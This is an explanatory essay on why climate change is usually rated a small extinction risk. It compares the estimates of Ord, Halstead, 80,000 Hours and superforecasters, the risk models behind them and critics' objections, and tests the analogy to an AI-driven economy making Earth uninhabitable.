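# Why climate change is rarely rated an extinction risk, and what that means for arguments that AI-driven industry could make Earth uninhabitable

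## The risk estimates and the analogy they bear on

Climate change is the warming of the Earth's surface and the resulting shifts in weather, ice and sea level. Its main cause is carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas, which builds up in the air and slows the escape of heat to space. It is the best-known case of industry damaging the whole planet, and the damage was an unintended by-product of supplying electricity, food and transport.

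Yet people who estimate the chance of human extinction usually rate climate change a far smaller risk than artificial intelligence (AI). The philosopher Toby Ord did so in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours thinks climate change is hundreds of times less likely to cause extinction directly than dangers such as catastrophic pandemics.

Some writers fear that an economy run by machines might change the environment until humans could no longer live in it, even if no person or machine wanted them dead. This differs from much of the worry about AI, which concerns systems that turn against people or people who use AI as a weapon. Climate change, the obvious precedent, is strong evidence that many actors can damage a shared planet without meaning to. But if the risk of extinction from climate change really is tiny, then perhaps damage of this kind tends to stop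 well short of killing everyone.

### Kinds of catastrophe

Extinction means the death of every human being. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which people never recover. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but need not cause extinction. Writers disagree about how large that share must be, so a probability of "global catastrophe" means little without a stated threshold.

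The same scenario can fall under one of these headings and not another. 80,000 Hours considers a world 13°C warmer than before industry, which it thinks is very unlikely and about the hottest the Earth could get on a timescale too short for people to adapt. An expert it consulted guessed that drought and failed harvests in such a world would kill hundreds of millions of people. More than seven billion would survive, so this would not be extinction. It would be a global catastrophe if the threshold is 100 million deaths, but perhaps not if the threshold is a tenth of humanity, a little over 800 million people. It would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never rebuilt, which 80,000 Hours thinks is implausible. Someone who doubted that industrial civilisation could restart might agree with 80,000 Hours about every physical detail of the 13°C world and still give a quite different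 figure for existential risk.

Estimates also differ in which causes of death they include. Direct risk is the chance that heat, lost harvests or rising seas themselves kill everyone. Indirect risk is the chance that warming leads to extinction by causing something else, such as a war between great powers. 80,000 Hours thinks the indirect risk is larger, but even including it, rates the risk from climate change as more than ten times smaller than that from nuclear war or pandemics. If a drought helps to start a nuclear war, one researcher may count the deaths under climate and another under nuclear weapons, so anyone who adds the two estimates will count the same deaths twice.

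The fear about a machine economy is mostly a fear of direct risk. It concerns habitability loss, a change to the environment that leaves nowhere on Earth where humans can live. If nobody intended that outcome, the result would be side-effect extinction, meaning extinction through activity that was not aimed at killing people. The direct risk from climate change is therefore the natural figure to compare it with, and this is the smaller and less disputed part of the climate estimate.

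### How a change in energy becomes a change in temperature

Sunlight heats the Earth, and the Earth loses that heat by emitting infrared light. It absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over the whole globe and over day and night. Its temperature holds steady when it emits the same amount and rises when it emits less. Hotter objects emit more, so warming raises the emission until it matches the absorbed sunlight again.

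Radiative forcing is a change in this balance, in watts per square metre, measured before the surface temperature has had time to respond. Carbon dioxide produces a positive forcing because it absorbs outgoing infrared light. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts the total human forcing since 1750 at 3.10 watts per square metre, with a range of 2.35 to 3.83. Carbon dioxide accounts for 2.37 of this. Methane, other greenhouse gases and ozone add more, while airborne particles, many of them from burning fuel, reflect sunlight and reduce the total by about 1 watt per square metre. Heat that machines release at the surface is part of the same balance, so a watt of it warms the planet roughly as much as a watt that carbon dioxide traps.

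Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, links the forcing to a temperature. The preindustrial concentration was about 278 parts per million, so a doubling means 556. Each doubling adds about the same forcing, whatever the starting point. In 2025 the concentration was 425.6 parts per million, which is about 61% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Forster and colleagues measured 2.37 watts per square metre of forcing from that increase, which implies about 3.9 for a full doubling.

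If the Earth were a simple sphere at a single temperature, doubling carbon dioxide would warm it by about 1°C, enough to emit the extra 3.9 watts per square metre. Such a sphere emits energy in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. It emits 240 watts per square metre at about 255 kelvin (−18°C), and one more degree raises that by 4 × 240 / 255, or about 3.8 watts. The real atmosphere is more complicated, and Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, gives 1.2°C for a doubling with everything else held fixed.

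As the Earth warms, the air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and clouds change too. Suppose that these feedbacks add a further 0.6°C for each degree of warming. Then the initial 1.2°C leads to another 0.72°C, which leads to another 0.43°C, and so on. The total is 1.2 / (1 − 0.6) = 3°C.

The same formula helps explain why the worst cases are hard to exclude. If the feedback is 0.7 instead of 0.6, a doubling causes 4°C of warming. At 0.8 it causes 6°C. Each equal increase in the feedback adds more warming than the last. Ord recounts that the likely range for climate sensitivity stayed at 1.5 to 4.5°C for about forty years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has since narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C and considers it 95% likely that the true value is below 5°C.

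With 3°C as the working figure, the rule of thumb is:

eventual warming ≈ forcing × 0.77°C per watt per square metre

The constant is 3 divided by 3.9. Across the IPCC's likely range it runs from about 0.64 to 1.03. It can also change as the planet heats up, because feedbacks can strengthen or weaken, so the rule is much more reliable for 3 watts than for 30.

The rule gives the eventual warming. At 0.77°C per watt, today's forcing of 3.10 watts would cause about 2.4°C of warming if it lasted for centuries. The Earth has warmed much less than that so far because the oceans take up about nine-tenths of the surplus heat and are slow to warm. Forster and colleagues estimate that human activity had warmed the surface by 1.37°C by 2025. By the rule, that much warming should have cancelled about 1.8 of the 3.10 watts, leaving the planet absorbing 1.3 watts per square metre more than it emits. Their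 estimate of the actual surplus, from measurements made mainly in the ocean, is 1.12 watts for 2013 to 2025. The two figures are fairly close, given the wide range on the forcing and the simplicity of the rule.

### How warm it is now, and where current policy leads

Human-caused warming is rising by about 0.27°C per decade, according to Forster and colleagues. Individual years vary around that trend. 2024 was 1.51°C above the 1850–1900 average, and 2025 was 1.39°C above it. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, reports in *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026) that the average for January to September 2026 was about 1.47°C above the pre-industrial level. A very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide, was under way at the time.

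Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an assessment of governments' policies from November, projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. If governments also kept every promise they have announced, including long-term ones, the figure would be 1.9°C. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports a slightly higher projection for current policies, 2.8°C, from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

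All of these figures are far below 13°C. Extinction estimates depend much less on the central projection than on hotter cases, in which people burn far more fuel than now seems likely or the climate responds far more strongly than the IPCC expects. Ord thinks both have become less likely since he wrote his book. Many of the direst studies of climate damage assumed a pathway called RCP 8.5, in which the forcing reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. That implies about 6.5°C of eventual warming by the rule of thumb. Ord judges that the world is clearly not on that path and is heading between the two lowest of the four original pathways, at 2.6 and 4.5 watts, or about 2 to 3.5°C.

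### The analogy in premises

The argument from climate change to AI seldom appears in a fully explicit form. Set out step by step, it goes something like this:

1. Many actors each gain from an activity.
2. The harm from the activity falls on an environment that they all share.
3. Warnings do not stop the activity in time.
4. AI-driven industry would have the same structure, on a larger scale.
5. So AI-driven industry could make the Earth uninhabitable.

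Climate change illustrates how private gain can cause shared harm. Imagine a hundred equal countries, and suppose that burning one more tonne of coal earns the country that burns it $50 but causes $200 of damage spread evenly over all of them. That country bears only $2 of the damage, so it comes out $48 ahead. The same is true for every other country, but if all of them burn the coal, each gains $50 and suffers $200. This can happen even if every country is well informed and none is malicious. In reality, the poorest people suffer most from warming and have generally done least to cause it, which further weakens the incentive to stop. These incentives make climate change what 80,000 Hours calls "a tricky global coordination problem".

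Warnings about climate change have a mixed record of prompting action. Governments have failed to act in time to keep warming below 1.5°C, the goal they set in the 2015 Paris Agreement. UNEP now considers a breach inevitable after "decades of insufficient climate action", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a news article on the agency's annual report. Limiting the overshoot to the lowest level UNEP still thinks possible would require emissions to fall 45% by 2035, but countries' current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%. *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap* (Shah, 2026) quotes Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the UNEP report, as saying, "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions and now we're facing the consequences."

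But people did respond to the warnings, if slowly. Carbon Brief notes that emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year since 2016. In 2025 they were about level with the year before, at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (a unit that counts other greenhouse gases by their warming effect). Ord credits human action with lowering emissions below what they would otherwise have been, but Climate Action Tracker finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years, as setbacks have cancelled out advances. The warnings did not work in time to prevent serious harm, either because they came too late or because people heeded them too little. The argument about AI requires a stronger claim, that warnings would fail to stop the activity before the planet became unliveable, and climate change has not tested that.

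Climate change cannot illustrate the premise about AI-driven industry, because that premise is a forecast. The premise combines two claims, that a machine economy will be vastly larger than today's and that it will have a similar structure, and either could be true without the other. A vastly larger economy might be controlled mostly by a single government or AI system, which would then suffer all the damage it caused. Or the economy might still consist of many competing firms but never grow large enough to make Earth uninhabitable. The analogy is also limited because the people who burn coal need breathable air, food and tolerable temperatures, whereas machines might not need any of the conditions that keep humans alive.

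The conclusion does not follow from the four premises as they stand, because a shared environment can get much worse and remain habitable. According to 80,000 Hours, a large part of the Earth's land would still be habitable even with 13°C of warming. To show that industry on a larger scale would make Earth uninhabitable, proponents would have to estimate how much hotter or more toxic AI-driven industry would make the planet, and explain why people could not shelter from it.

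## The view that warming is very unlikely to cause extinction

Few people have published a number for the chance that climate change will end humanity. Most of those who did estimated how much carbon people will burn, how far that will warm the planet, and whether anyone could live through the result, and they arrived at a very low number. Their figures still range from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in a million, and much of that spread arises because they are estimating different things.

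### Ord's 1 in 1,000

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000, a figure based on judgement rather than a model. He put the total existential risk for the century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI and about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, so climate change made up well under 1% of the total. In his 2022 report *Climate Change & Longtermism*, John Halstead traces Ord's climate figure largely to the possibility that burning fossil fuels could set off a runaway greenhouse, in which the planet heats until its oceans evaporate, or the somewhat milder state thought to precede it. Halstead did some of the research for Ord's climate section and now thinks the figure is far too high.

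Ord also thinks the risk has fallen, though he gives no new estimate. His reasons are that the worst emissions pathways now look unlikely and that the IPCC has narrowed its range for climate sensitivity. The older range left about a 1 in 6 chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C, and he says much of the existential risk came from those cases.

He distinguishes between these two changes. People lowered the risk from emissions by acting differently, whereas the news about climate sensitivity showed that the risk had been lower all along. Burning more fuel could therefore undo the first improvement but not the second, though new evidence might still raise estimates of climate sensitivity.

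### From carbon to harm

Halstead's report is the most detailed attempt to calculate the risk rather than rely on judgement. Between 1750 and 2017 people emitted about 431 billion tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels and cement. Halstead estimates that another 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon could be recovered from fossil fuels. Some climate studies have assumed 5 or even 10 trillion, but he objects that much of this is coal nobody could extract. Burning 3 trillion tonnes would take about 400 years. It would also require an odd combination of events, with coal mining technology improving greatly while progress in low-carbon energy, which already has strong government support, slowed dramatically. He cites a projection by Liu and Raftery that implies cumulative emissions of roughly 550 to 1,200 billion tonnes by 2100, with 90% confidence.

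Halstead thought that under 2022 policies, the most likely warming was 2.7°C, with about a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. He also expected climate policy to strengthen. If people burned all 3 trillion tonnes, he thought the most likely warming would be 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than about 9.5°C.

To estimate the harm, he relies on economic studies that add up the damage sector by sector. They put the losses at 4°C of warming at the equivalent of about 5% of world output, and average incomes should have risen several times over by then. He admits that these studies leave out tipping points and wars, and that the losses would fall mostly on poor countries. Little research covers much hotter worlds, but he judges that even 10°C would spare the higher latitudes, and that it would take more than 20°C to wipe out food production in the main growing regions.

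### Three models of direct risk

Halstead then multiplies these pieces together in three ways. The first model uses the chance of burning all recoverable fuel, which he puts at 1 in 500,000 over all time, and the chance that doing so would trigger a runaway or moist greenhouse. One researcher he consulted guessed 10% for the latter:

1/500,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 5 million

The second model supposes that everyone would die if warming passed 10°C, and uses the 1 in 6 chance of roughly that much warming if all the fuel is burned:

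1/500,000 × 1/6 = 1 in 3 million

The third concerns a study by Schneider and colleagues, published in 2019, in which ocean clouds break up once carbon dioxide passes about 1,200 parts per million and add 8°C to the warming. Halstead gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching that concentration, and a 50% chance that the effect is real, and supposes that it would kill everyone:

1/100,000 × 1/2 = 1 in 200,000

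He therefore says he struggles to get the direct risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. He thinks the risk from burning all the fuel would be at least ten times smaller over the next hundred years alone.

The second factor in each model is deliberately pessimistic. Halstead thinks 10% is too high for a runaway, and doubts that either 10°C or the cloud effect would kill everyone. But these factors hardly affect the result, because even if burning all the fuel were certain to cause extinction, the first two models would give a probability of only 1 in 500,000.

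The answer depends far more on the chance that people burn the fuel at all. If that chance were 1 in 100, the first model would give 1 in 1,000, which is Ord's figure, and the second would give 1 in 600. Halstead says the literature contains no estimates for such extreme emissions. He infers from Liu and Raftery that the chance of burning 3 trillion tonnes by 2100 is "well below 1%", then uses a rough model of his own to get from there to 1 in 500,000. The same is true of the third calculation. Elsewhere in the report he says the chance of passing 1,200 parts per million this century is probably below 0.1%. If it were 0.1%, the third model would give 1 in 2,000.

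The second model also leaves out the case where people burn much less than 3 trillion tonnes but the climate is unusually sensitive. Suppose there were a 1 in 500 chance of burning half that amount, and then a 1 in 10,000 chance of warming passing 10°C. That would add a risk of 1 in 5 million, which is more than one and a half times the model's whole estimate. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that a smaller, much more likely amount of burning can add substantially to the total risk even if it is much less likely to be lethal.

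A high estimate is still implausible. It would require solar panels and batteries to stop improving, or governments to turn against them, and people to keep mining coal that was increasingly hard to extract for centuries as the planet became miserable to live on. But the low estimate is mostly a forecast about energy and economics, and only partly a finding of climate science. Halstead notes that the standard economic scenarios do not allow for advanced AI speeding up growth. 80,000 Hours' *Climate change*, the full version of its profile of the problem, mentions new technology that uses a lot of energy as one way emissions might start rising again.

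### The war model

Halstead models indirect risk as a longer chain of events, in which warming damages farming, the damage causes civil conflict, and the conflict draws in other states and raises the chance of a war between major powers. Such a war then makes it more likely that AI, an engineered disease or an unforeseen technology will destroy humanity's future. His best guess is that this chain carries about a 1 in 100,000 risk of existential catastrophe, and he finds it hard to get an estimate above 1 in 1,000.

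Some links in the chain have better support than others. Halstead cites a study by Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz which found that a civil war raises the chance of a military dispute between two states by 50 to 80%, though most such disputes stop short of war. The popular idea of water wars has less support. A survey of water disputes from 1948 to 2000 found no formal wars and far more treaties than fights.

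The economic link is disputed. At 4°C of warming, one study that Halstead cites estimates that India's income per person in 2100 would be 8% lower than without climate change, and another estimates that it would be 80% lower. He prefers the first kind of study. Even with an 80% loss, Indians would be more than three times as rich as today. He also doubts that economic trouble does much to cause wars between states.

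He assumes that all of the risk comes from two conflicts, India against Pakistan and India against China. He sees little connection between the climate and a war over Taiwan or the expansion of NATO. In his pessimistic version, climate change accounts for a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan, and civil conflict accounts for a fifth of the risk of war between them this century. Climate change therefore accounts for about 7% of the risk of war between them. He also assumes that conflict between India and Pakistan accounts for 10% of the danger that great-power war creates through AI, 30% through biology and 20% through other technologies.

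Ord's figures allow a rough estimate based on those inputs. He attributes 10 percentage points of existential risk to AI, 3 to engineered pandemics and 3 to unforeseen technologies. If all of this risk came from great-power war, the India–Pakistan share would be 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.5 percentage points, and 7% of that is about 1 in 600. If only a tenth of it did, the result would be about 1 in 6,000. Halstead's estimate of 1 in 1,000, which also depends on other inputs, falls between the two.

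The result depends heavily on his decision to leave out the United States and China, the two countries he thinks most likely to develop transformative AI. Suppose that the prospect of war between them contributes 1 percentage point of existential risk, and that climate change makes such a war 1% more likely. This would add 1 in 10,000, ten times his best guess for the whole chain. He may well be right that the true effect is smaller than 1%, but nobody has measured it, and he says there is almost no literature on many of these inputs.

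### The figures from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours puts the direct risk even lower, guessing that there is less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of the planet getting hot enough for climate change to cause extinction directly. It doesn't give a time period for this estimate.

80,000 Hours takes the worst case for each of the commonly cited threats (heat, rising seas and failed harvests) and asks whether anyone would survive. Rising seas are the easiest to rule out. If all the polar ice melted, which would take centuries, sea level would rise by about 80 metres on the highest estimate it found. That would flood fifty of the world's major cities but leave the vast majority of land dry. Parts of Tokyo sank by about four metres in the twentieth century, at a rate similar to the IPCC's worst projections for sea level rise, and the city adapted. 80,000 Hours is also not very worried about the loss of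 other species. Losing every pollinating animal, for example, might cut farm production by around 10%.

The profile's estimate of the indirect risk, about 1 in 10,000, has much less support than its estimate of the direct risk. The profile describes how climate change might cause migration, weaken governments and make it harder for countries to cooperate, but its claim that the indirect risk is at most "a few orders of magnitude" above the direct one is a guess. An earlier version, which a reader quotes in the discussion of the profile's 80,000 Hours cross-post, put the indirect risk at about 1 in 1,000, at most one order of magnitude above the direct risk. The indirect estimate has fallen by a factor of ten, while the assumed maximum ratio of indirect to direct risk has grown.

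There is no obvious reason why the ratio of indirect to direct risk should be fixed. Something might be incapable of killing everyone by itself and still be a major cause of wars. Halstead offers a rule of thumb that greater direct risks tend to have greater indirect effects, because anything that can kill billions of people will also disrupt politics. This is a decent reason to rank climate change below engineered pandemics for both direct and indirect risk, but it does not quantify either.

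Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the profile, has defended an estimate of 1 in 10,000 on different grounds. He argues that the frightening scenarios require many rare events to happen together, and that a large catastrophe falls far short of an existential one. He concedes that there may be many such scenarios, which would raise the total risk.

### What forecasters were asked

The best-known forecasting tournament cannot be used to check these numbers, because it did not ask how likely climate change is to cause extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions about politics and economics. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, lists its extinction forecasts by cause. The list includes AI, nuclear weapons,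 engineered and natural pathogens, and dangers that people do not cause, such as asteroids, but not climate change. The organisers' announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, likewise names only nuclear weapons, biology and AI as the global risks on which they sought forecasts, alongside dozens of related shorter-term questions.

The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, from all causes by 2100. The medians for the listed causes add up to a little under 0.5%, of which AI accounts for 0.38%. The difference of about half a percentage point is not a forecast for climate change or any other particular cause, because the organisers asked about the total separately and medians from separate questions need not add up.

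Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022) did ask about climate change. It put 22 questions to superforecasters, whose combined estimate was a 1% chance that climate change will be a cause of human extinction by 2100. That is ten times Ord's figure and at least ten thousand times the direct figure from 80,000 Hours.

The word "cause" has an unusually broad meaning here. Good Judgment Open's *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022), a version of the question for the general public, counts climate change as a cause if it is "necessary, but not necessarily sufficient" for extinction. If a drought caused by climate change led to a nuclear war that killed everyone, and the war would not have happened without the drought, climate change would count, even if many other factors were also necessary. A forecaster could therefore give 1%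 while thinking there was no chance of climate change killing everyone directly.

Even so, the figure looks too high. The superforecasters in the tournament gave 1% for extinction from all causes combined. If both numbers were right, climate change would have to play a part in nearly every possible extinction, including those that begin with AI. The two groups answered different questions, so their forecasts did not strictly contradict each other. But most of the forecasters in the climate study saw no way for warming to eliminate the species, and 1% is high for people who believe that. Good Judgment Open also warned that it would not score forecasts on its version of the question, so participants had less reason than usual to distinguish between 1% and 0.01%.

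### Why the figures differ so much

| Estimate | Outcome | What counts | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | Direct risk | Next 100 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| Halstead, direct | Extinction | Direct risk | All time | Hard to raise above 1 in 100,000 |
| Halstead, indirect | Existential catastrophe | Great-power war | Some inputs are for this century | About 1 in 100,000; hard to raise above 1 in 1,000 |
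| 80,000 Hours, direct | Extinction | Direct risk | Not stated | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, indirect | Extinction | Other risks made worse | Not stated | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Good Judgment | Extinction | Any chain that needs climate change | By 2100 | 1 in 100 |

Definitions explain some of the gap. Halstead describes Ord's figure as a probability of extinction, but it also covers a collapse from which people never recover. Writers often blur this distinction. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the field, says that existential risk is a broader idea than extinction, but that it may use the two terms interchangeably.

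Ord and Halstead disagree more than it first appears, because Halstead's estimate covers all of the future and is still smaller than Ord's estimate for one century. On Halstead's 10°C model, the risk over the next hundred years would be less than 1 in 30 million, at least 30,000 times smaller than Ord's estimate. The main reason is that Ord leaves room for the possibility that the science, or his understanding of it, is badly wrong, and Halstead's multiplication leaves much less. Different definitions could hardly explain so large a gap.

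The estimates are also less independent than they appear in a table. Halstead worked on Ord's chapter, and 80,000 Hours thanks Halstead for his help with its profile. The Forethought Foundation commissioned the Good Judgment study in conjunction with William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, and the book's website hosts Halstead's report. Three of the ten experts who commented on the superforecasters' work also reviewed Halstead's. The estimates may all be right, but they could also share a mistake that comparing them would not reveal.

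### Can anyone be more than 99.9% sure?

A natural objection is that nobody understands the climate, let alone the next few centuries of politics, well enough to be more than 99.9% sure of anything so complicated. If so, no estimate below 1 in 1,000 is justified. The arithmetic behind this worry is sound:

overall risk = (chance the analysis is right × risk if it is right) + (chance it is wrong × risk if it is wrong)

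Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and a 1 in 20 chance of extinction if it is. The total risk is then about 1 in 1,000, whether the analysis itself gives 1 in a million or 1 in a trillion.

But a blanket rule against going below 1 in 1,000 would be absurd. Anyone could list a thousand separate ways for humanity to die out in the next century. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, and they were independent, extinction would be about 63% likely. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000, so he does not follow such a rule. A very low estimate also does not require extreme confidence about any single step. If extinction needs four things to go wrong, and each has a 1 in 10 chance given the ones before it, the total is 1 in 10,000. This works only if the later chances take account of the earlier failures, because a world that kept burning coal through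 centuries of worsening heat might also be bad at looking after its people.

Halstead and 80,000 Hours also reply that unknowns could make the risk lower as well as higher. 80,000 Hours points out that the IPCC thinks it improbable that all its lines of evidence about climate sensitivity are biased in the same direction, so errors should mostly cancel out. Halstead adds that models might also be wrong about cooling, and that without our emissions the world might enter a new glacial period, which would threaten farming too.

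This reply is weaker than it sounds, because errors that cancel out on average still make extremes more likely. If the best guess for climate sensitivity is 3°C and the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, the chance of a value above 5°C is about 1 in 30,000. With a standard deviation of 1°C, the chance is 1 in 44, which makes that outcome roughly 700 times as likely. The possibility of a glacial period also gives the reply little support. According to the IPCC report that Halstead cites, models produce no new glaciation for 50,000 years if carbon dioxide stays above 300 parts per million. Even if emissions did protect people from the ice, that benefit would not reduce the danger of heat.

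Evidence from the distant past is a better answer, because it does not depend on the same models. Halstead notes that the Earth has been upwards of 17°C hotter several times without a runaway that killed all life. If the models are wrong about clouds or steam, the error would have to be one that did not show up in those periods. He accepts that this leaves some doubt, since the Sun is now slightly brighter and the planet may have been lucky, and he says he does not know how to put a bound on that doubt.

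That doubt matters more for an estimate of direct risk below 1 in 1,000,000 than for one somewhat below 1 in 1,000, which can still hold despite a fair amount of error. If there is even a 1% chance that the reasoning behind the lower estimate is seriously mistaken, the risk of extinction in that case would have to be less than 1 in 10,000 for the estimate to hold, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that about a mistake they have not found.

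## The view that the risk is unknown, not small

Some researchers think nobody has properly investigated whether climate change could cause human extinction, which makes low estimates of the risk less reliable. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, call the possibility of collapse or extinction from climate change "a dangerously underexplored topic". Luke Kemp studies existential risk at Cambridge, and his ten co-authors include the climate scientists Johan Rockström and Timothy Lenton. They see ample reason to suspect that warming could cause a global catastrophe, but they give no probability for that or for extinction. Their argument allows for a very small risk, because they object only to others' confidence that it is small.

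### Why they are worried

Kemp and colleagues think that research has concentrated on 1.5 and 2°C of warming, partly because governments chose those targets and partly because climate scientists are wary of sounding alarmist. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) reports that more than 60% of the IPCC authors in a survey by the journal *Nature* expected at least 3°C by the end of the century, but fewer than 10% of the mentions of temperature rise in IPCC reports were of 3°C or more. Climate Action Tracker's projection of 2.7°C under existing policies is slightly lower than those scientists expected, but its range extends past 3°C, so the gap in research still matters.

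They also stress that the climate might respond more strongly than expected, and cite an 18% chance that climate sensitivity is above 4.5°C. This looks too high. The IPCC's likely range now ends at 4°C, so if the remaining probability is split evenly above and below the range, about 17% lies above 4°C and less above 4.5°C. The 18% figure fits the older, wider range better.

Kemp and colleagues give four reasons to fear a global catastrophe:

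1. Climate change contributed to the collapse of many past societies and to all five of the great mass extinctions.
2. It could set off other disasters, such as wars between states or new epidemics.
3. Many smaller harms, such as lost land, hunger and economic damage, could combine until whole systems fail together.
4. It could leave people less able to recover from something else, such as a nuclear war.

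The historical evidence supports a fear of collapse much better than a fear of extinction, since people outlived all of those collapses. It also suggests that the weather only partly explains them. Kemp describes two similar droughts in the Maya city of Caracol. The city showed few signs of breakdown during one, but the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis, when the city was also suffering from war and inequality.

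To support the third reason, they estimate how many people will live in extreme heat. On a fairly high path for emissions and population, about 2 billion people in 2070 would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with about 30 million today. Many of these places are in states that are already fragile. This shows where trouble might start, but not how likely it is to spread to the rest of the world.

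### What would count as a catastrophe

Kemp and colleagues complain that researchers call warming "catastrophic" or "existential" without defining either word. They propose two thresholds, both of which also involve severe disruption to critical systems such as food. "Global decimation" is the loss of at least 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people today, and a global catastrophe is the loss of 25%, or roughly 2 billion. They admit that the numbers are partly arbitrary, though a 10% loss has historical precedent and a 25% loss does not.

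They define extinction risk as the probability that humans die out within a given period, and an "extinction threat" as a plausible and significant contributor to that risk. They concede that "plausible" and "significant" are ambiguous. Suppose the total risk of extinction this century is 1 in 100, and climate change contributes 1 in 10,000, which is 80,000 Hours' guess for the indirect risk. Climate change would then account for 1% of the total, and two people who accept these numbers could still disagree about whether that is significant.

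### How harms combine

People who give low estimates mostly start from a hazard, such as heat, and ask whether it could kill everyone. Kemp and colleagues treat risk as the product of the hazard, how many people are exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how they and their governments respond. They give the example of a cyclone that wrecks a city's electricity supply shortly before a deadly heatwave. Most residents would have survived the cyclone alone, and those with air conditioning might have survived the heatwave alone. Estimating the deaths from each separately would miss the people who die because the two came together.

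Failures can also spread between countries. If a harvest fails, governments may ban food exports, which raises prices in countries that depend on imports and may cause unrest there. Kemp and colleagues compare this to the financial crisis of 2007–08. But trade can also relieve shortages by letting regions with good harvests feed regions with bad ones.

In *Re-Framing the Threat of Global Warming*, Richards, Lupton and Allwood mapped the links from climate change through food insecurity to societal collapse, drawing on 41 earlier studies. Kemp considers this perhaps the best study of such chains so far. However, nobody can derive a probability from a map of causes without also working out how strong each link is and how often people break it.

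Kemp doubts that any single hazard would directly cause extinction, so on direct risk he is closer to Halstead than the tone of the debate suggests. He criticizes Ord for mainly asking whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, because people could die out on a planet where survival was still possible. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, makes a similar point about a world 20°C hotter. Some coasts and highlands might stay cool enough to live in, but they might have poor soil or too little rain, and the people who reached them might still not survive.

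This is a good objection to treating "some places remain habitable" as proof of survival. It is a weaker objection to Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000, which already allows some chance that people die out even though they could have survived.

### A war that interrupts geoengineering

Warming might also do little harm until some other disaster struck, and then prevent the survivors from recovering. Kemp and colleagues call this latent risk. Halstead's war model leaves it out, because the model includes warming as a cause of war but not its effects on the survivors. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) works through an example.

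It begins with stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This might cost as little as several billion dollars a year, and countries could have it working within about ten years. But the particles fall out within about five years, so somebody has to keep replacing them. They also don't remove carbon dioxide, so if people keep burning fossil fuels, the amount of warming being masked keeps growing.

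Suppose the particles are offsetting 3°C of warming when a nuclear war or pandemic makes it impossible to keep spraying them. Baum and colleagues cite simulations in which the temperature then rises by about 2°C per decade, so the full 3°C might return in about fifteen years. At today's rate of 0.27°C per decade, the same warming would take about 110 years.

The survivors would be farming by hand as their fuel and fertiliser ran out, in a climate that changed every few years. They might not know which crops would now grow, or might not have the seeds. After a nuclear war, soot from burning cities would first make the Earth much colder. Then the soot and the sprayed particles would both clear, and the heat would return. Baum and colleagues say they cannot rule out extinction, and that there is "virtually zero understanding" of how well a society could cope after such a collapse.

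The first disaster would have to be enormous to stop all the spraying. If many countries were able to spray, any one of them could take over from the others, and Baum and colleagues think even the Second World War would not have been destructive enough to stop them all. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, add that restarting within several months would prevent the rapid warming. They think a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk. The danger comes from hiding a lot of warming for a long time without cutting emissions.

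Some invented numbers show which step matters most. Say there is a 1 in 10 chance that the world comes to depend on heavy spraying, a 1 in 50 chance that a disaster then stops it everywhere, and a 1 in 100 chance that the returning heat kills off survivors who would otherwise have lived:

1/10 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 1 in 50,000

The answer would be 1 in 2,500 if the last chance were 1 in 5, but 1 in 5 million if it were 1 in 10,000. There is some evidence about the first two steps, such as the cost of spraying and the number of nuclear weapons, but hardly any about the last.

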